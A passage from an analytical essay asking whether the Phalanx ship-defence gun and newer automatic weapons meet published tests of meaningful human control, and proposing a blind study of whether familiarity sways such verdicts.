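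Freer's main example is the container ship Atlantic Conveyor, which was carrying helicopters and stores to the Falklands in May 1982 when two Exocet missiles hit her and killed 12 men. He writes that she lacked defences partly because of concerns about whether arming her was legal. After her loss the Royal Navy fitted close-in weapons to many of its ships, including the supply ships of the Royal Fleet Auxiliary, which have civilian crews, so there is a precedent for putting these guns on ships with civilian sailors. But Britain has no Phalanx systems to spare for now, because it rotates its stock of up to 41 between active ships and ships in refit.

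Phalanx suits the idea well because it brings its own radar and computer and needs little from the ship except electrical power and cooling water. But the gun can work even when nobody aboard knows which aircraft are friendly. A warship's crew has other ways to find out, while a container ship has only a bridge crew and a navigation radar meant for avoiding collisions. An escort could radio its own picture of the airspace to the ship, but the gun is proposed because there may be no escort.

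The main question is therefore who would supervise the gun. The merchant crew could probably learn to switch it on, but Docherty says that this is not enough for control of any such weapon. A naval team would be much better. The formula that Boulanin and colleagues cite suggests three people for a weapon of this kind, or nine to cover three watches a day. Twenty ships would then need 180 trained people, not counting the technicians, who take six to eight months to train. A navy that is short of warships may well be short of these people too.

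Automatic fire is very poorly suited to merchant traffic, because merchant ships need protection most in narrow waters, which they share with fishing boats, tankers and other nations' helicopters. In the Strait of Hormuz, the inbound and outbound shipping lanes are each two miles wide and two miles apart, so ships in opposite lanes can pass within reach of each other's stray rounds. Ships in a convoy would be even closer together.

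Freer's plan would also put decoys and automatic guns on ships sailing close together, as Missouri and Jarrett were. He warns that a warship's decoys may lure missiles onto the ships it is protecting, as happened to Atlantic Conveyor. The Gulf accident shows that one ship's decoys may also draw another ship's gunfire. Later versions of Phalanx have better radars and may no longer fire at chaff, but a navy should test that before it fits convoy ships with both decoys and guns.

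The proposal still has merit, because a crew facing an Exocet is better off with an imperfectly supervised gun than with no defence. The 12 men killed on Atlantic Conveyor might have lived if the ship had carried one. A merchant ship could probably pass the SIPRI and Red Cross test if a naval team ran the gun, kept it in manual mode until a warning came, blocked it from firing towards nearby ships and had a live picture of the air traffic. The ship would fail if a merchant crew left the same gun in automatic mode all the way through the strait.

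## Would an unfamiliar weapon with the same features pass?

If Phalanx passes a test of human control because of its features, a new automatic gun with the same features must pass too, even if no navy has ever used it. Such a gun would fire only at fast objects heading for a crewed ship, have the same short range as Phalanx, stay on for the same periods and give a supervisor the same override. Anyone who accepted Phalanx but rejected the new gun would be judging them by how familiar they are.

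If a new weapon would fail the test without a certain feature, Phalanx must also fail if it loses that feature. A framework that lets strong controls make up for weak ones may allow a weapon to pass without some features, but it must do so equally for old and new weapons.

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) similarly says that a basic definition should be "time-neutral", meaning that nobody should design it to ensure that autonomous weapons do or don't already exist. It criticises Britain's old definition for failing to meet this standard.

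A navy may still reasonably ask for more trials of a new gun, because it knows less about how the gun behaves. But if the new gun has evidence as good as an established gun's and still gets a worse verdict, that verdict is based on habit.

### Changing one feature at a time

Three sets of published criteria are detailed enough to apply to altered versions of Phalanx. The first is the 2020 framework by Boulanin and colleagues, and the second is the Red Cross position paper, ICRC (2021), which proposes both bans and limits. The third is in Enemark's *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his 2023 evidence to a British parliamentary committee. He asks, among other things, whether people control the choice of target and the decision to fire, whether they can step in in time, and whether they trust the machine too much. He would accept looser control when the targets are objects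 and few civilians or friendly forces are nearby.

The table applies the criteria to four changes. Some entries are inferences, because the authors were not writing about an altered Phalanx.

| Change to Phalanx | ICRC | Boulanin and colleagues | Enemark |
|---|---|---|---|
| It targets people | Banned | A person must at least supervise, probably in every case | Needs stricter control |
| It recognises targets from learned images | Banned if people cannot predict and explain its effects | Harder to supervise, so other limits must be tighter | Greater risk of misplaced trust |
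| It roams without a crew | Needs limits on area | Needs strict limits on area and time, which may not be enough | Fails if nobody can call it off |
| It runs unattended for days | Fails on duration and supervision | Needs much tighter limits on everything else | Fails, because nobody can step in |

Making people the targets has the clearest effect on whether a weapon passes, for reasons unrelated to the weapon's age. The ICRC doubts that any target profile could reliably reflect whether a soldier has surrendered or been wounded.

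Crewed aircraft are a harder case, and the one where the usual acceptance of Phalanx looks most like habit. The ICRC lists aircraft among the objects that existing autonomous weapons target, so it seems to count a jet with a pilot as an object. But Boulanin and colleagues note that the ethical concerns about targeting people could extend to military aircraft with people inside. A new roadside gun might fire automatically at any low-flying helicopter on a suitable course. Someone who would insist on a human decision before each of its shots should insist on the same for Phalanx when crewed aircraft may be in range.

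The next change replaces the speed-and-heading profile with a camera and software trained on pictures to recognise missiles. In 2024 the US Department of Defense tested a gun that aims in roughly this way, Bullfrog, which uses computer vision to point a machine gun at drones. Such a gun might tell a friendly helicopter from a missile, which Phalanx cannot do. But its mistakes would be harder to foresee, and that could bring it under the ICRC ban. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that keeps learning in service almost certainly could not undergo the testing the law requires. Software that stops learning before the trials avoids that problem, though it may still be hard to explain.

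There can be a good reason to prefer the gun with the cruder profile if its mistakes are predictable. Suppose Phalanx would fire at one friendly aircraft in 1,000, always a fast jet, while the camera gun would fire at one in 5,000, with no pattern that anyone can find. The Phalanx crew can switch automatic mode off when a friendly jet is due. If they manage this nine times out of ten, the rate falls to one in 10,000. That is half the rate of the camera gun, whose crew can't tell which aircraft are at risk. These numbers give a sound reason to prefer Phalanx, but the preference would be hard to defend if the camera gun's rate were one in 50,000.

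Letting the weapon roam would be a smaller change than it sounds, because a ship gun already moves, but it would lose the crew that travels with the gun and watches its surroundings. Israel's Harpy is a roaming weapon of this kind, a loitering munition that searches an area for radar signals and dives into their source. It targets only objects, and its design limits how long and how far it can fly. Enemark still finds human control lacking, because people may come close to the radar and nobody can be sure of calling the weapon off. Harpy has drawn this criticism even though its development began in the 1980s.

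Phalanx cannot notice bystanders either, so it escapes this objection only if someone aboard can notice them and stop the gun in time.

Leaving Phalanx in automatic mode for three days with nobody at the panel would fail the ICRC criteria. Boulanin and colleagues might allow it in an empty stretch of sea, but probably not near a shipping lane. None of these criteria exempts older weapons, so on paper an old weapon can fail too. In practice, people say that Phalanx passes without asking how long a given crew leaves it on. Out of habit, they extend a judgement that fits some uses of the gun to all of them.

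### Guns that face people

South Korea's SGR-A1, a robot sentry for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, resembles Phalanx in several ways. It stays at a fixed post, defends a line and can hit targets only up to 800 metres away. Its cameras, sensors and pattern-recognition software can spot a person two miles away by day. In *The South Korean Sentry*, Velez-Green (2015) defends the gun partly because no civilians live in the zone, which makes it a controlled environment. He writes that engineers at Samsung, the maker, therefore programmed the gun to identify anyone there as an enemy. Docherty makes a similar argument for Phalanx, though the targets in that case are missiles rather than people.

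Accounts of the human's role differ. In 2007 the leader of Samsung's team said a human should make the final decision about whether to shoot, and in 2010 a company spokesman said the guns could not fire automatically. But Velez-Green cites several reports that the gun can choose and engage targets while an operator only supervises. He thinks Samsung and South Korea could not admit this, largely because campaigners had already brought the gun so much bad press.

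The SGR-A1 would be troubling in automatic mode even if the demilitarised zone were always free of civilians. North Korean soldiers have occasionally crossed it to defect, and a defector is not attacking anyone. The gun can reportedly recognise raised hands, but a defector under fire from his own side may not stop to raise them.

Israel's Sentry Tech guns, which the army installed along the Gaza fence from 2007, can find a target and stay aimed at it, but they cannot fire until a soldier at a remote screen decides to shoot. Israeli sources say that authorising a kill is complex but can take less than two minutes. Sentry Tech leaves much more of the decision to a human than Phalanx does in automatic mode. Yet soldiers have shot dozens of people with it, while the documented Phalanx accidents have killed two. A weapon can pass a test of human control and still do far more harm than one that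 fails it, because the test does not measure how well the human decides.

The ICRC said in 2021 that, to its knowledge, users of border sentry guns still had to authorise each use of force. It warned that a software upgrade or a change of doctrine could remove this requirement. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, partly supports this warning. Its maker reports that all customers have set it to require human confirmation. But according to StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, customers can have most of its safety features changed so that software controls the firing.

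Enemark argues that human control is less meaningful when an operator can give it up by flicking a switch. Phalanx has such a switch, between manual and automatic mode. Anyone who counts the switch against Super aEgis II should count it against Phalanx too, although flicking it has worse consequences when the gun targets people.

### Newer guns that shoot at objects

The sentry guns are newer than Phalanx, and they target people. To separate the effects of these two differences, we need to look at new weapons that target objects.

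In May 2025 Ukraine unveiled Sky Sentinel, a turret that uses radar and AI software to aim a heavy machine gun at drones. It reportedly shot down its first Shahed, a one-way attack drone with nobody aboard, without human input. Members of the public were soon donating money to buy more turrets. This suggests that people can accept an automatic gun without decades to get used to it. The evidence is weak, though, because a country under regular air attack will welcome most things that work, and donating to buy a turret is different from judging whether it passes the test for human control.

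A careful assessor might well give Sky Sentinel a worse verdict than Phalanx gets in open ocean. Bullets that miss a drone can come down on the town below. A Shahed is also slow, which weakens the argument that a person has no time to decide. A small town needs 10 to 30 turrets. If each turret counts as one vehicle with one payload, the staffing formula that Boulanin and colleagues cite calls for 21 to 61 people on duty. Even if that is too many, one operator could hardly watch 30 turrets.

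Iron Dome is better evidence. Israel first used it in 2011, about three decades after Phalanx entered service, and Docherty accepts both systems for the same reasons. Set beside the other cases, her judgement fits a pattern:

| | In use for decades | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at people** | Anti-personnel mines: a 1997 treaty bans them | SGR-A1: campaigners object |
| **Aimed at objects** | Phalanx: usually accepted | Iron Dome: Docherty accepts it |

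The verdicts vary with the type of target, not the age of the weapon. We would expect this if principle mattered more than habit, but four cases cannot prove it. Mines, for instance, also lack a supervisor and can stay active for years, so the type of target may not be the only reason for the ban.

### When the criteria came after the guns

Phalanx had been at sea for more than thirty years before anyone wrote criteria for meaningful human control, and some authors based their criteria partly on how armed forces use such weapons. The ICRC describes existing limits on targets, duration and area, situations of use, and human supervision, then recommends legal limits in much the same categories. It also calls its proposed ban on targeting people "grounded in present practice". Boulanin and colleagues find their three groups of controls in existing military practice and recommend that new rules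 draw on it.

This order of events does not make the verdict false. Engineers checked the theory of stone arches against arches that masons had already built, and the theory is no worse for it. But if the test was modelled on these guns, their passing it is no new evidence that the verdict is right.

It would be circular to accept the guns only because they meet the criteria, and the criteria only because the guns meet them. But the criteria also have some independent support, which avoids the circularity. The ICRC points out that a missile is always a military object, whereas a car may be a lawful target in the morning but not by the afternoon. That point and the argument that a user's knowledge goes out of date would both hold even if ship-defence guns didn't exist.

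The criteria may rest on too favourable a description of existing practice. The ICRC says that most autonomous weapons spend only short periods in autonomous mode, but it gives no figures. If crews in fact leave ship guns in that mode for days, they fail a criterion that was partly inspired by their supposed practice. That would count against the guns, but it would also show that they do not automatically meet the criteria.

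Reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls, is a method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. We start with judgements we are confident about and look for a principle that explains them. Then we test the principle on other cases, and when it conflicts with a judgement, we revise whichever has less support.

We might start from the judgements that Phalanx may fire automatically at missiles and that mines may not be left to detonate when people approach. The principle "automatic fire only at objects" explains both, but it doesn't settle whether a gun may fire automatically at a crewed jet. If we count enemy warplanes as objects, a new gun may also search for and attack them automatically. If we exclude anything with people inside, Phalanx must be in manual mode whenever crewed aircraft may be in range. Either revision is reasonable if we apply it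 to every weapon. It is unreasonable to keep rewriting the principle until Phalanx passes in every mode and every place, because then no case could ever count against the gun.

It is fair to ask defenders of Phalanx which uses of it would fail the test. One example is leaving it running for three days in a busy strait with nobody at the panel. If they can't name any, they are probably defending the gun rather than applying a principle.

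A well-known weakness of reflective equilibrium is that it can make a shared prejudice look coherent. If Bode and Watts are right that decades of practice have shaped what people find acceptable, our confident judgements about Phalanx may reflect such a prejudice. One remedy is to ask people who do not know they are judging Phalanx.

### Scoring weapons without their names

SIPRI and the Red Cross came fairly close to testing this at their 2019 workshop, which used fictional weapons that varied in their surroundings, target profile, sensors, effects, loitering time and reliance on machine learning. But Boulanin and colleagues report general lessons from the workshop, not whether each weapon passed, so it cannot show whether a familiar name helps a weapon pass. Docherty, Crootof, and Amoroso and Tamburrini cannot show this either, because they all knew which gun they were judging.

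In a blind scoring study, assessors, perhaps military lawyers, naval officers and campaigners, would read a page on each weapon. The page would state the weapon's targets, surroundings, time in automatic mode and supervision, but not its name, maker or country. A random half of the assessors would read that the weapon has been in service since 1980, and the other half that it is a new design. All other details would be the same, including the error rate in trials, so that assessors could not use age as a clue to reliability. If assessors judge by features, both groups should pass the weapon about equally often.

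The study would not need to be large. If 80 per cent of assessors passed the old gun and 65 per cent passed the new one, about 135 assessors in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It would be harder to stop assessors recognising the weapon, because any naval officer would identify an automatic radar-guided gun on a warship. The researchers could move the gun to an invented setting, such as a crewed offshore platform, and ask afterwards whether the description reminded anyone of a real weapon.

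Researchers could also vary the features themselves. Using two versions each of the targets, surroundings, duration and supervision would give 16 different weapons, or 32 if each were presented at both ages. The assessors' answers would show how much each feature counts, and whether they let strong limits make up for poor supervision or fail every weapon that nobody can stop in time.
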